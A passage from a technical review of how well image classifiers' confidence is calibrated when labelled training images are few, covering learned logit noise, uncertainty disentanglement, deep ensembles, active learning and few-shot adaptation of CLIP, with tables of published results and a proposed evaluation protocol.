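Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, added correlations between classes. People who label dogs confuse the Appenzeller with the Entlebucher, two similar Swiss breeds, far more often than either with an elephant. The variance of the gap between two logits is

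$$\text{Var}(z_a - z_b) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(z_a, z_b)$$

A negative covariance adds noise to the gap between the two breeds' logits without changing the noise in the gap between either breed and the elephant. The network learned an average covariance of −0.24 for the two breeds from ordinary ImageNet labels.

With 1,000 classes, a full covariance matrix has a million entries. Collier and colleagues instead give each class its own noise plus a weighted sum of a few shared noise sources, 15 for ImageNet. This needs far fewer parameters at that scale, but still too many for comfort with a small dataset, which might have 100 training images. In a network with 256 units before the output and ten classes, the independent standard deviations need 2,570 extra parameters, and each shared source needs another 2,570.

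In *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the features before the output layer, which reduces the number of parameters when there are very many classes. They also learn $\tau$ on the training images, with no held-out set, on the grounds that overfitting is unlikely with 12.8 million to 4 billion images and only a few passes over them. Even at that scale, when they set aside a quarter of each training batch for tuning $\tau$, those images stopped behaving like held-out data after the first pass. Learning $\tau$ on the training images is therefore not reliable when a network is trained on 100 images for hundreds of passes.

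### Why a fitted training set teaches no noise

The main doubt about the method for small training sets is an argument with three premises:

1. The network fits every training label with a wide gap between the true class and the others.
2. On an image whose label the network fits this way, noise raises the loss.
3. The loss depends only on the training images.

If all three hold, no error remains on the training images for the noise to explain, so the loss does not train the network to predict more noise for new images that it will misclassify.

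The first premise describes how a large network usually ends up after long training on few images, because its logits keep growing even after it classifies every training image correctly. The second follows from the two-class case, where more noise lowers confidence in the true class whenever the gap is positive, and the third describes how training works.

The argument doesn't imply that the predicted noise is 0. At a gap of 10, the loss is 0.00005 without noise and 0.0025 with noise of 3, so removing the noise would barely reduce the loss. The noise may stay near its level when the network finished fitting the labels, but it has less and less effect as the logits grow.

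It also does not cover the period before the network fits its labels. Early in training, the network misclassifies many training images, and it can learn which kinds of image to assign more noise. Some of this learning could be preserved by early stopping, or by random crops and flips, which make the labels harder to fit.

Results on ImageNet suggest that the noise slows the growth of overconfidence without stopping it. Collier and colleagues trained a 152-layer ResNet in 2021 for 90 passes over the training set and again for 270:

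| | Accuracy, 90 → 270 passes | NLL, 90 → 270 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 76.5% → 76.7% | 0.98 → 1.08 |
| Independent logit noise | 78.3% → 78.7% | 0.88 → 0.95 |
| Correlated logit noise | 78.5% → 79.3% | 0.86 → 0.92 |

All three became more accurate with longer training, but their NLL got worse, which points to poorer calibration. NLL rose by 0.06 or 0.07 with noise and by 0.10 without it. ImageNet has more than 1,000 training images per class, so a network trained on ten per class would fully fit its training data much sooner.

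A second objection would apply even if the network estimated the noise perfectly. The estimate would give no warning about the hairless cat from the earlier example, because the photograph is clear and the problem is that the training set lacks similar images. Kendall and Gal themselves point out that aleatoric uncertainty alone can't identify images unlike the training data.

A researcher can check whether the learned noise is informative by replacing each image's $\sigma_k$ with the average over all images and recomputing the NLL on held-out images. If the NLL doesn't get worse, the second set of outputs helps no more than a single temperature could.

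### Which premises fail when labels are wrong

Suppose 20 of 100 training photographs have the wrong label. A network tends to learn the common pattern first, so for a while it disagrees with those 20 labels. During that time the first premise is false, and the second doesn't apply to the 20 photographs, because adding noise to their logits lowers their loss. The third still holds, but the training images now contain some information about noise. If the wrong labels are concentrated on blurred photographs, the network can learn to add noise to the logits of blurred photographs in general.

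This lasts only until the network fits the wrong labels too. Englesson and colleagues tracked the version with correlated noise as it trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly replaced labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled validation images rose early and then fell as it began to fit the wrong labels, at which point the first premise is true again.

Whether noise can prevent this depends on how predictable the errors are. When labels are wrong at random, nothing in a photograph indicates that its label is wrong, so the network can single it out only by memorising it. Systematic errors are learnable. Englesson and colleagues tested both kinds and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images:

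| | CIFAR-10, 40% of labels redrawn at random | CIFAR-100, 40% of labels moved to the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 56.6% | 37.0% |
| Logit noise, $\tau = 1$ | 58.5% | 37.4% |
| Logit noise, tuned $\tau$ | 63.6% | 41.1% |
| Correlated logit noise, tuned $\tau$ | 62.9% | 45.8% |
| Logistic-normal model | 81.4% | 61.2% |

Kendall and Gal's version barely improved on plain softmax in either case. Correlations between classes helped with the systematic errors but not the random ones.

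The last row is Englesson and colleagues' own method, which turns classification into regression on the logits. It softens each label slightly, so that the target for the labelled class is a finite logit, about 7 with ten classes, before a tuned scaling. Because the target is finite, training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. The loss is the regression loss above, extended to several outputs, and it discounts large errors in the same way. For predictions, the method discards the noise and uses only the mean logits. The table reports accuracy, so it shows how well the method resists wrong labels but doesn't measure the calibration of its confidence.

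Ambiguous images are harder to handle than wrong labels when the dataset is small. If two specialists would disagree about a retinal photograph but only one labelled it, the network can fit that label with a wide logit gap, as it would for a clear image. It could learn about the disagreement only from similar photographs with different labels, and a training set with ten images per class may contain none.

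### Three experiments on shrinking training sets

True aleatoric uncertainty doesn't depend on the number of training images, so a good estimate of it should stay about the same as the training set shrinks. Three groups tested whether their estimates did, and each got a different result.

Kendall and Gal combined logit noise with Monte Carlo dropout and trained on a quarter, half and all of CamVid, a set of 367 road scenes in which every pixel has a class label. The aleatoric estimate, an average entropy over test pixels, was 0.106, 0.156 and 0.111, while the epistemic estimate fell steadily by about 30%. They describe the aleatoric uncertainty as roughly constant. The three values show no trend, but that description is loose because the highest is almost 50% above the lowest. In a similar experiment on estimating distances in photographs, a regression problem, the aleatoric values varied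 much less, at 0.506, 0.521 and 0.485.

CamVid also isn't short of labels in the usual sense. At the resolution used in the experiments, each image has 172,800 pixels, so even a quarter of the training set has about 16 million labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, but the network still gets much more information from each image than a single label would provide.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained ensembles on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Their networks had no noise outputs, and the aleatoric estimate was the average entropy of the members' predictions, as in the entropy split for dropout. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.71 with 1% of the data to 0.16 with 10% and 0.05 with all of it, while the estimate for MNIST fell from 0.034 to 0.004.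 A second method, which approximates the posterior around a single trained network, gave a similar fall on CIFAR-10 but no steady trend on MNIST.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the aleatoric estimate rose as they added training images, both with dropout and with ensembles.

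| | Aleatoric estimate | Network | Training data | Result as the data grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | Learned logit noise | DenseNet with dropout | 25% to 100% of CamVid | 0.106, 0.156, 0.111 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Average entropy | Ensemble of ten large networks | 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10 | Fell from 0.71 to 0.05 |
| De Jong and colleagues | Both | Small network, with dropout or in an ensemble | 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10 | Rose |

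### The orthogonality criterion

De Jong and colleagues argue that a pair of uncertainty estimates must be both consistent and orthogonal. The estimates are consistent if each one follows the uncertainty it is supposed to measure, and orthogonal if neither responds when only the other kind of uncertainty changes. Consistency isn't enough, because reporting the total uncertainty twice, once as "aleatoric" and once as "epistemic", would produce two numbers that both rise whenever they should.

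Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so the researchers change one at a time. Removing training images raises only the epistemic uncertainty, and randomly swapping labels raises only the aleatoric. In each experiment, the fall in accuracy stands in for the rise in true uncertainty. They compute the correlation $\rho$ between each estimate and minus the accuracy, and combine the four results into one error:

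$$\frac{1}{4}\Bigl(|\rho_{\text{alea, labels}} - 1| + |\rho_{\text{epi, size}} - 1| + |\rho_{\text{alea, size}}| + |\rho_{\text{epi, labels}}|\Bigr)$$

Here "size" marks the experiment with fewer images and "labels" the one with swapped labels. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. For networks with dropout on CIFAR-10, the correlations were:

| | Ideal | Learned logit noise | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|---|
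| Fewer images, aleatoric estimate | 0 | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| Fewer images, epistemic estimate | 1 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Swapped labels, aleatoric estimate | 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Swapped labels, epistemic estimate | 0 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The combined error was 0.66 for the learned noise and 0.30 for the entropy split. With learned noise, the epistemic estimate is how much the mean logits vary between dropout passes. Wrong labels strongly affected this estimate, although they should not, and the shortage of training images, which it should reflect, hardly affected it. Kendall and Gal recommended this combination of learned noise and dropout for capturing both kinds of uncertainty.

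A correlation shows the direction of a change but not its size. An estimate that correlated perfectly with accuracy would fail the test as badly if it rose from 0.100 to 0.101 as if it doubled. The test also uses averages over a whole dataset, so a good score wouldn't guarantee a sensible split for any single photograph.

### Model, estimator or training length?

The choice of estimator can't explain why Wimmer and colleagues saw a fall while de Jong and colleagues saw a rise. De Jong and colleagues computed both estimates, and for ensembles on CIFAR-10 the correlations were almost identical (−0.900 for the learned noise and −0.902 for the average entropy). Wimmer and colleagues also used average entropy, ensembles and CIFAR-10, but found the opposite trend.

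Wimmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had about 64 million parameters, while de Jong and colleagues' had three convolutional layers and roughly 100,000 parameters. But a larger network should fit 500 images more easily and so be more certain, not less. Wimmer and colleagues confirmed in a separate test on tabular data that extra capacity lowers the aleatoric estimate. Their MNIST network was about as small as de Jong and colleagues', and its aleatoric estimate still fell with more data.

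The remaining difference is the length of training, which varied widely on small training sets. Wimmer and colleagues allowed at most 200 passes over the training data and stopped after five without improvement on validation images. With 500 images (1% of CIFAR-10) and batches of 256, this allows at most about 400 weight updates, compared with up to 35,000 for the full dataset. De Jong and colleagues increased the number of passes as the data shrank. Their networks made 100 passes over the full dataset and would have made 10,000 over 1% of it, which is around 40,000 updates in both cases.

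After a few hundred updates, a network may have learned little, and its probabilities are still spread over many classes, so its aleatoric estimate is high. After 40,000 updates on 500 images, it has had enough time to fit every label and enlarge its logits, so the estimate is low, although the noise in the images is the same. The argument about fitted training sets predicts the rise that de Jong and colleagues found. With few images, the network is wrong more often but counts less of its uncertainty as noise.

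De Jong and colleagues tested this explanation on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. When they used 100 passes for every training-set size, the networks underfitted the small sets and gave higher aleatoric estimates. A stronger test would repeat the comparison on CIFAR-10 and record the estimate throughout training on the same 500 images. Kendall and Gal's flat result is harder to explain, but they reduced their data only fourfold, while the other two groups reduced theirs a hundredfold.

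De Jong and colleagues also saw their own trend reverse when they trained an ensemble of three 18-layer ResNets, pretrained on ImageNet, for 50 passes each on CIFAR-10. The aleatoric estimate fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.90 or stronger. They attribute the reversal to pretraining. But if they used 50 passes at every training-set size, the smallest sets again received far fewer weight updates than the largest, and training length could explain some of the reversal.

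## How the methods compare as the number of training images changes

Training length also complicates the most direct comparison of confidence methods across training-set sizes, which Valdenegro-Toro published in 2021. The study cut Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 down to between 1 and 5,000 images per class and trained each method on five random draws at each of nine sizes. All seven methods used the same small network:

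| Method | Source of the confidence | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | One pass through one network | None |
| MC dropout | Average over random removals of units | One dropout layer before the output layer, rate 0.25, 50 passes |
| MC DropConnect | Average over random removals of single weights | Output layer only, rate 0.25, 50 passes |
| Flipout | Average over weights drawn from learned normal distributions | Output layer only, 50 passes |
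| Deep ensemble | Average over separately trained networks | Five networks |
| DUQ | Distance between the image's features and a learned centre for each class | One pass |
| Gradient uncertainty | Size of the loss's derivatives if the predicted class were the true one | One confidence value per image |

Accuracy was similar for all seven methods, with the ensembles slightly ahead at most training-set sizes. On test images, every method became better calibrated as the training set grew. Deep ensembles and Flipout seemed the best calibrated overall, DUQ was erratic at some sizes, and gradient uncertainty was the worst. Valdenegro-Toro also tested how well uncertainty separates images like those in the training set from images of other kinds, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The ensembles did less well on some of those tests, and no method was best at every size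 and on every measure.

All methods except gradient uncertainty were well calibrated on their training images at every size. This means very little at the smallest sizes, because a network that fits its ten training images with confidence near 1 has a training ECE near 0 regardless of what it has learned.

With few training images, uncertainty easily separated the training images from the test images. The networks were noticeably less sure about the test images, which gave some warning that their predictions might be wrong, but their confidence did not fall enough to keep them calibrated.

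### What the seven methods can and can't show

Some of the ranking follows from how Valdenegro-Toro set up the methods. The gradient method rescales its scores so that the most uncertain image in a set gets a confidence of 0 and the least uncertain gets 1. An image's confidence therefore depends on which other images are in the set, so there is no reason to expect it to match accuracy.

The network used for MC dropout had only one dropout layer, just before the output. The results are therefore weak evidence about dropout throughout the network, where the image features also vary between passes.

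Flipout is a form of variational inference, but this version left out the prior. In the variational loss, the penalty for departing from the prior should keep the weights uncertain when there are few images. Without this penalty, the Bayesian argument doesn't explain Flipout's good calibration on small training sets.

DUQ had by far the lowest confidence when the training set was small. Valdenegro-Toro takes this as a sign that its uncertainty estimates are correct. But low confidence is an improvement only if it roughly matches the accuracy, and DUQ's calibration on test images was mixed below 50 images per class.

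The study did not include temperature scaling, negative log-likelihood or a logit-noise classifier, and no other experiment in this section tests a logit-noise classifier. The evidence on that baseline is indirect. Collier and colleagues measured its ECE with 40,000 training images. The experiments on shrinking training sets tracked the size of the noise estimate, which doesn't show whether confidence matched accuracy.

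The closest evidence in Valdenegro-Toro's study comes from a toy problem in which networks fit a noisy curve. Flipout followed the curve fairly closely with fewer than 100 points, but fitted it poorly when it also had to learn the noise level. This is a reason to be cautious about learned noise on small datasets, but fitting a one-dimensional curve is very different from classifying images. This evidence does not show whether a logit-noise classifier is better calibrated than plain softmax at 20 images per class.

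### ECE falls, but so does the error rate

More precise figures come from active learning, where people use a partly trained network to help choose which images to label next. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, measured calibration as the number of labels grew, averaging over ten runs. One of their baselines used randomly chosen new images, so its results show how the calibration of an uncorrected softmax changes with training-set size.

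With random selection on MNIST, the ECE on the images that still had no label (for the network, at least) fell from 0.287 with 20 labels to 0.130 with 120, 0.084 with 220, 0.070 with 320 and 0.060 with 420. Bui and colleagues also report results on separate test images, from a quarter of the way through the labelling to the end:

| | Labelled images | Test accuracy | Test ECE | ECE divided by error rate |
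|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 120 → 420 | 82.7% → 93.2% | 0.121 → 0.058 | 0.70 → 0.85 |
| SVHN | 1,750 → 5,500 | 81.7% → 87.6% | 0.139 → 0.103 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 270 → 1,020 | 71.4% → 77.9% | 0.238 → 0.200 | 0.83 → 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 → 11,000 | 54.5% → 63.8% | 0.338 → 0.287 | 0.74 → 0.79 |

The ECE fell on all four datasets, but the error rate fell proportionally faster, so the last column rose. If the MNIST networks were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 94.8% with 120 labels and 99.0% with 420. Those confidences imply error rates of 5.2% and 1.0%, but the actual rates were 17.3% and 6.8%. The networks therefore went from making about three times as many errors as their confidence implied to nearly seven times as many.

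(If some bins were underconfident, mean confidence was lower than this and the mismatch smaller.)

I would read most of the improvement in ECE as a by-product of better accuracy. 

Confidence rose with accuracy and stayed far above it. This matches the limiting case in which every confidence reaches 1 and the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the error rate.

With random selection, the ECE should be nearly the same on the unlabelled images and the test images. It is on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 with 3,500 labels it is 0.285 on the unlabelled images and 0.338 on the test images. Bui and colleagues attribute such differences to their own selection method, which uses the unlabelled images to estimate calibration. Random selection doesn't do that, so the difference on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

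### Few labels, many images

Semi-supervised learning also trains on unlabelled images. Often, the network labels these images itself and trains on the labels that seem reliable. UPS works this way, using MC dropout to decide which labels to keep. In *NP-Match*, Wang, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2022) tested UPS on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes and 100,000 additional unlabelled images.

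They measured the uncertainty calibration error, which groups images by uncertainty instead of confidence and compares each group's average uncertainty with its error rate. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction.

| | Labelled images in total | Error rate | Uncertainty calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 → 250 → 4,000 | 5.26% → 5.11% → 4.25% | 7.96% → 7.02% → 5.82% |
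| STL-10 | 40 → 250 → 1,000 | 30.82% → 9.77% → 6.02% | 17.23% → 9.65% → 5.69% |

With four labels per class, UPS misclassified about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, while the supervised networks of Bui and colleagues misclassified 36% with 11,000 labels. The number of labels per class is therefore a poor measure of how scarce the data is when a method also learns from unlabelled images.

The uncertainty calibration errors can't be compared with ECE values, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have an uncertainty calibration error above 0. Suppose a ten-class network always gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and is right 90% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.14, while its error rate is 0.10.

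On CIFAR-10 the score is higher than the error rate at every training-set size. That can happen only if uncertainty exceeds the error rate in some groups, so overconfidence alone can't explain the score. Wang and colleagues did not test a softmax version of UPS, so their results show how calibration changed with the number of labels but not whether dropout improved it.

### Deep ensembles as a reference

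A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained on the same images, each starting from different random weights and usually given the images in a different order. Each network can be very overconfident even when the average is not. If three of five networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01, the average is 0.60.

Ensembles suit small training sets, where many different settings of the weights fit the images perfectly. MC dropout is meant to capture the same uncertainty, but its masks all remove units from a single trained network, whereas the members of an ensemble can learn different features. An ensemble requires training and running several networks, but this takes little compute with 200 training images.

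Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained ensembles of 100 ResNets with 18 layers on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about 200 per class. Single networks were wrong on roughly half the test images or more. Yet the ensembles' calibration curves stayed close to the diagonal. Jiang and colleagues give no calibration error for this size, but they do for 10,000 training images:

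| What differed between the 100 networks | ECE |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.036 |
| Order of the images only | 0.041 |
| Training images only | 0.027 |
| All three | 0.020 |

Someone with only 10,000 labels couldn't obtain the two lowest values, because they come from networks trained on different sets of 10,000 images, which together use more than 10,000 labels. A fair comparison uses 0.036 and 0.041 instead. The single 18-layer ResNets of Bui and colleagues had an ECE of 0.287 with 11,000 labels, although they were about as accurate as the single networks here. The training differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in ECE is large.

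Unlike standard deep ensembles, those of Jiang and colleagues counted votes, so the confidence in "cat" was the share of networks that predicted it. Voting works much less well with few networks, since five networks can only produce confidence values that are multiples of 0.2. A related calibration error, which adds up the gaps for all classes, rose from 0.098 with 100 networks to 0.278 with five. Averaging the softmax probabilities discards less information. The five-network ensembles in Valdenegro-Toro's study used averaging and were among the best calibrated.

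The same experiments suggest a way to estimate accuracy without labels. Take the photographs that a fraction $q$ of the networks call healthy and the rest call diseased. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

When a fraction $q$ of the networks call a photograph healthy, two networks chosen at random disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the votes are calibrated, a fraction $q$ of such photographs are healthy. A random network is wrong on a healthy one with probability $1-q$ and on a diseased one with probability $q$, so its error rate is also $2q(1-q)$. A clinic could therefore estimate the error rate by training two networks on its 200 scans and counting how often they disagree on unlabelled scans. If they disagree on 30% but have a mean confidence of 0.95, they are overconfident, because that confidence implies an error rate of only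 5%.

With 2,000 training images, the disagreement between networks trained on the same images was typically within about 30% of the error rate. But the argument for using disagreement to estimate error depends on the ensemble being calibrated, and Jiang and colleagues point out that checking calibration requires labels.

Ensembles also did well outside image classification. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) used 16 numbers describing a column's stiffness to predict whether it would buckle, with 200 to 10,000 training examples. For ensembles of ten networks, error and ECE generally fell together as the training set grew. Ensembling improved both scores on all seven of their datasets, while temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 examples helped only sometimes. All seven are two-class problems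 from simulated mechanics, so the weak result for temperature scaling may not carry over to photographs with many classes.

### What can spoil a comparison

Valdenegro-Toro trained for 100 passes over the data at every training-set size, in batches of 64, which gives 100 weight updates with one image per class and about 78,000 with 5,000. De Jong and colleagues instead kept the number of updates roughly constant, which means thousands of passes over the smallest sets. Long training inflates the logits, so small training sets probably look less harmful when the number of passes is fixed than when the number of updates is fixed. Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network once it classified every training image correctly, which may have helped its calibration.

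In Bui and colleagues' demonstration code for active learning, the network keeps its weights from one labelling round to the next. If their experiments did the same, the later networks had trained for many more passes through the data as well as on more labels, so the extra training could explain part of the rise in confidence.

The choice of training images matters most when there are few of them. On MNIST, the ECE across Bui and colleagues' ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.025 with 120 random labels and 0.003 with 420. If two methods were each trained on a separate set of 120 labels, the difference between their ECEs would have a standard deviation of 0.035 by chance alone, or 0.016 with five sets each. A gap of 0.02 would then be weak evidence that one method is better.

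When the network chooses its training images, the mix of images changes as well as the number. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*, found that choosing images the network was uncertain about generally raised average accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points over random choice on standard image datasets. But on chest X-rays, one selection rule based on dropout averaged 78.3%, against 82.8% for random choice.

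This makes active learning a poor setting for comparing confidence methods. If softmax and MC dropout each choose their own images, they train on different sets, and any difference in calibration could come from the images. A calibration set chosen this way would also contain too many hard images, which would make the fitted temperature too high.

A difference in accuracy can produce a difference in ECE, even with random images. If two networks both have a mean confidence of 0.95 and are overconfident in every bin, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 65%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.30. The second network has a lower ECE only because it is more accurate. Ensembles benefit from this effect because averaging usually raises accuracy.

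Some comparisons use more labels than would be available when labelled images are few. Zhang and colleagues had 5,000 validation images when they chose their dropout rates for CIFAR-10, which is 25 times as many labels as a ten-class dataset with 20 images per class. Valdenegro-Toro mostly avoided this problem by using the same settings at every training-set size, though a dropout rate of 0.25 may suit some sizes better than others. The exception was the gradient method, which still came last on calibration even though its way of adding up the derivatives was chosen for its results in the experiments.

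The softmax baseline can also be unfairly weak. Valdenegro-Toro didn't use temperature scaling, so we can't tell from the study whether ensembles or Flipout would beat a corrected softmax. Bui and colleagues did test temperature scaling, but they set aside a fifth of the labelled images to fit the temperature, which leaves only 96 of 120 for training. Accuracy dropped markedly, and they concluded that their own selection method was also better calibrated. With cross-validation, they could have fitted the temperature and still trained the baseline on all the labelled images.

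### A fair test at 20 images per class

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether MC dropout, a logit-noise model or a deep ensemble gives better confidence than a temperature-corrected softmax with 20 labelled images per class. CIFAR-10 is a convenient place to test this, because it has enough images for many separate training sets and 10,000 more for testing. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Draw 20 training sets of 200 images at random, with 20 images per class and no image in more than one set. Use the same sets for every method.
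2. Choose the learning rate, weight decay, dropout rate and the logit-noise model's $\tau$ on SVHN, again with 20 images per class for training. Then freeze them, so that no method uses more than 200 CIFAR-10 labels.
3. On each training set, train five plain networks from different random starts, one network with dropout and one with logit noise.
4. Train every network for 5,000 updates with the same random crops and flips. Save it when it first classifies all its training images correctly, and again at the end.
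5. Fit a temperature for each method by five-fold cross-validation within the 200 images. Apply it after any averaging, so that it can't change the predicted class.
6. Score every method on all 10,000 test images, with and without its temperature.

One of the five plain networks is the softmax baseline, and all five form the ensemble. The dropout network makes two sets of predictions, one with dropout off and one averaged over 50 passes. Comparing the two sets isolates the effect of averaging.

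Each training set needs seven final networks and 35 more to set the temperatures by cross-validation, so the whole test takes 840 networks. Valdenegro-Toro's largest runs took up to 15 minutes on one graphics card for about 78,000 updates. At that speed, 5,000 updates take about a minute, and all 840 networks take about 14 hours. Choosing the settings on SVHN would take additional time.

The main score should be the NLL after temperature scaling, since it is strictly proper and needs no bins. The uncorrected NLL measures how well each method does without temperature scaling. Accuracy, the Brier score, AUROC and the difference between mean confidence and accuracy help explain where any gain comes from. The ECE is also worth reporting, with 15 equal-mass bins and 10,000 test images to keep its upward bias to about 0.01.

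It also helps to include a control that gives every prediction the same confidence, like the one Chidambaram and Ge used on ImageNet. Here, that confidence would be the classifier's accuracy as estimated by cross-validation. If this control has the best ECE, as it well might, nobody should choose a method on ECE alone.

For each training set, the researcher subtracts the baseline's score from the method's score, then averages the 20 differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±0.009. Because all the networks share one test set, resampling the training sets and test images together, while keeping each method paired with the baseline, would give a fuller interval.

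Comparing three methods with the baseline at two stopping points gives six comparisons. If no method were better or worse than the baseline, and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the six 95% confidence intervals would exclude zero about 26% of the time. The researcher should therefore name one main comparison in advance, or use confidence intervals of about 99.2% for all six.

If MC dropout beats the uncorrected softmax but not the corrected one, a temperature fitted on the same 200 images would do just as well, with one pass per image instead of 50. If the ensemble beats the corrected softmax on NLL but has the same AUROC and a similar gap between confidence and accuracy, it is probably better because it classifies more images correctly. Higher accuracy is a good reason to use the ensemble, but it isn't evidence that the ensemble's confidence is more reliable.

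## Starting from a pretrained network: does confidence hold up with few labels?

Most of the experiments on training-set size so far used networks trained only on the labelled images at hand. Someone with 200 labelled scans would now usually adapt a pretrained network, which has already learned from a large image collection. This makes the answers more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration. In recent studies with 1 to 32 images per class, the average ECE ranged from about 3% to over 20%. It depended heavily on how the researchers adapted the network and on whether the adaptation had covered the classes in the test images.

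### Three ways to adapt a network

Much of the recent evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP contains one network for images and one for text, and in a common version each turns its input into a list of 512 numbers. CLIP can classify a photograph without any training images for the task, which is called zero-shot classification, by comparing the photograph's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The logit of each class is the cosine of the angle between the photograph's list and the list for that class's phrase, multiplied by about 100. If cat and dog are the only classes and their cosines are 0.30 and 0.26, the logits are 30 and 26, and the confidence in "cat" is 0.98.

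There are three main ways to adapt such a model to a small labelled set:

- Training only a last layer, also called linear probing, keeps the image network frozen and fits one weight for each feature and class.
- Fine-tuning all weights continues the training of the whole network on the new images.
- Prompt learning keeps both networks frozen and replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned lists of numbers. The best-known method, CoOp, uses the same learned prompt for every class.

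| What training changes | Numbers to fit, 10 classes | Numbers to fit, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 5,120 | 51,200 |
| Prompt of 16 learned "words" | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| All weights of CLIP | about 150 million | about 150 million |

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) calls fine-tuning all the weights impractical when training data are limited. Another advantage of a learned prompt is that it works for classes without any labelled images, because the user can put a new class name after it, whereas a last layer trained on ten classes has no output for any other class.

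### Why pretraining could help, and where it could fail

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE cannot exceed its test error, which good pretrained features reduce. If pretraining lowers the error from 60% to 15%, the highest possible ECE for such a network falls from 0.60 to 0.15.

However, the adapted part can still overfit. With ten classes and ten images per class, the last layer has 512 features to separate only 100 images, so its logits can keep growing as they do in a network trained from scratch.

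Learned prompts can also make the confidence too low. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, derive a limit from the angle $\theta$ between the text lists of two classes. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, it is

$$\left|\ln \frac{p_a}{p_b}\right| \le 200 \sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

If training moves two classes to within one degree of each other, the right-hand side is 1.75. If those are the only two classes, the confidence can't exceed 0.85, however clear the photograph is.

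A similar limit applies when the prompt moves a class away from its zero-shot position. A shift of five degrees can change the class's logit by up to 8.7. Training counteracts harmful shifts for the classes it covers, but it cannot detect them for new classes because it has no labelled images of those classes. Fitting a temperature on the covered classes cannot detect them either.

### A last layer on frozen features

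In *BayesAdapter*, Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2024) trained last layers on frozen CLIP features for 11 datasets, with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 images per class and three random seeds. They allowed no validation images, so every method kept the same settings throughout.

One of the methods, CLAP, starts from the text lists $\mathbf{t}_k$ that zero-shot CLIP uses as weights, and adds a penalty for moving away from them:

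$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i} \ln p_{i,y_i} + \sum_{k} \lambda_k \lVert \mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{t}_k \rVert^2$$

BayesAdapter replaces the single set of weights with a normal distribution, which has a learned mean for each weight and a learned variance for each class. It then averages the predictions over random draws. The table gives averages over all datasets and training-set sizes:

| | ResNet accuracy | ResNet ECE | Vision transformer accuracy | Vision transformer ECE |
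|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | 54.1% | 24.3% | 62.8% | 20.2% |
| CLAP | 70.2% | 6.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |
| BayesAdapter | 69.5% | 4.2% | 76.4% | 3.8% |

The plain last layer was overconfident, with an ECE about half its error rate, so pretrained features alone didn't prevent serious miscalibration. Most of the improvement came with CLAP, which uses the knowledge in the text network. The Bayesian step added a smaller gain.

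CLAP was underconfident, and its calibration got worse with more images per class. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that becomes too restrictive as the data grow. Averaging over weights usually lowers confidence, so it is unlikely to fix underconfidence. BayesAdapter's gain over CLAP probably comes from keeping the weights less close to their starting values. A temperature below 1 might have helped CLAP as much, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

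Another test measured how many images each method could classify with at least 99% confidence while being right on at least 99% of them. With the ResNet, BayesAdapter achieved this on 13.4% of the test images and CLAP on 7.1%. The plain last layer failed the test at every level from 80% to 99%. With one training image per class, even the best methods failed at the 99% level.

*From Classification to Cross-Modal Understanding* (2025) reports similar failures on kidney tissue. With the fewest labelled images, some adapted models were inaccurate but highly confident. Calibration generally improved with more labels on a dataset from Cornell, but on one from Vanderbilt the ECE often stayed fairly high even as accuracy rose.

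### Learned prompts on familiar and new classes

In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) split the classes of 11 datasets into base and new classes. They trained prompts on 16 images per base class, then tested the two groups separately. Besides CoOp, they used MaPLe, which learns prompts for both the image and text networks, and KgCoOp, which keeps the text embeddings from learned prompts close to those from handwritten prompts.

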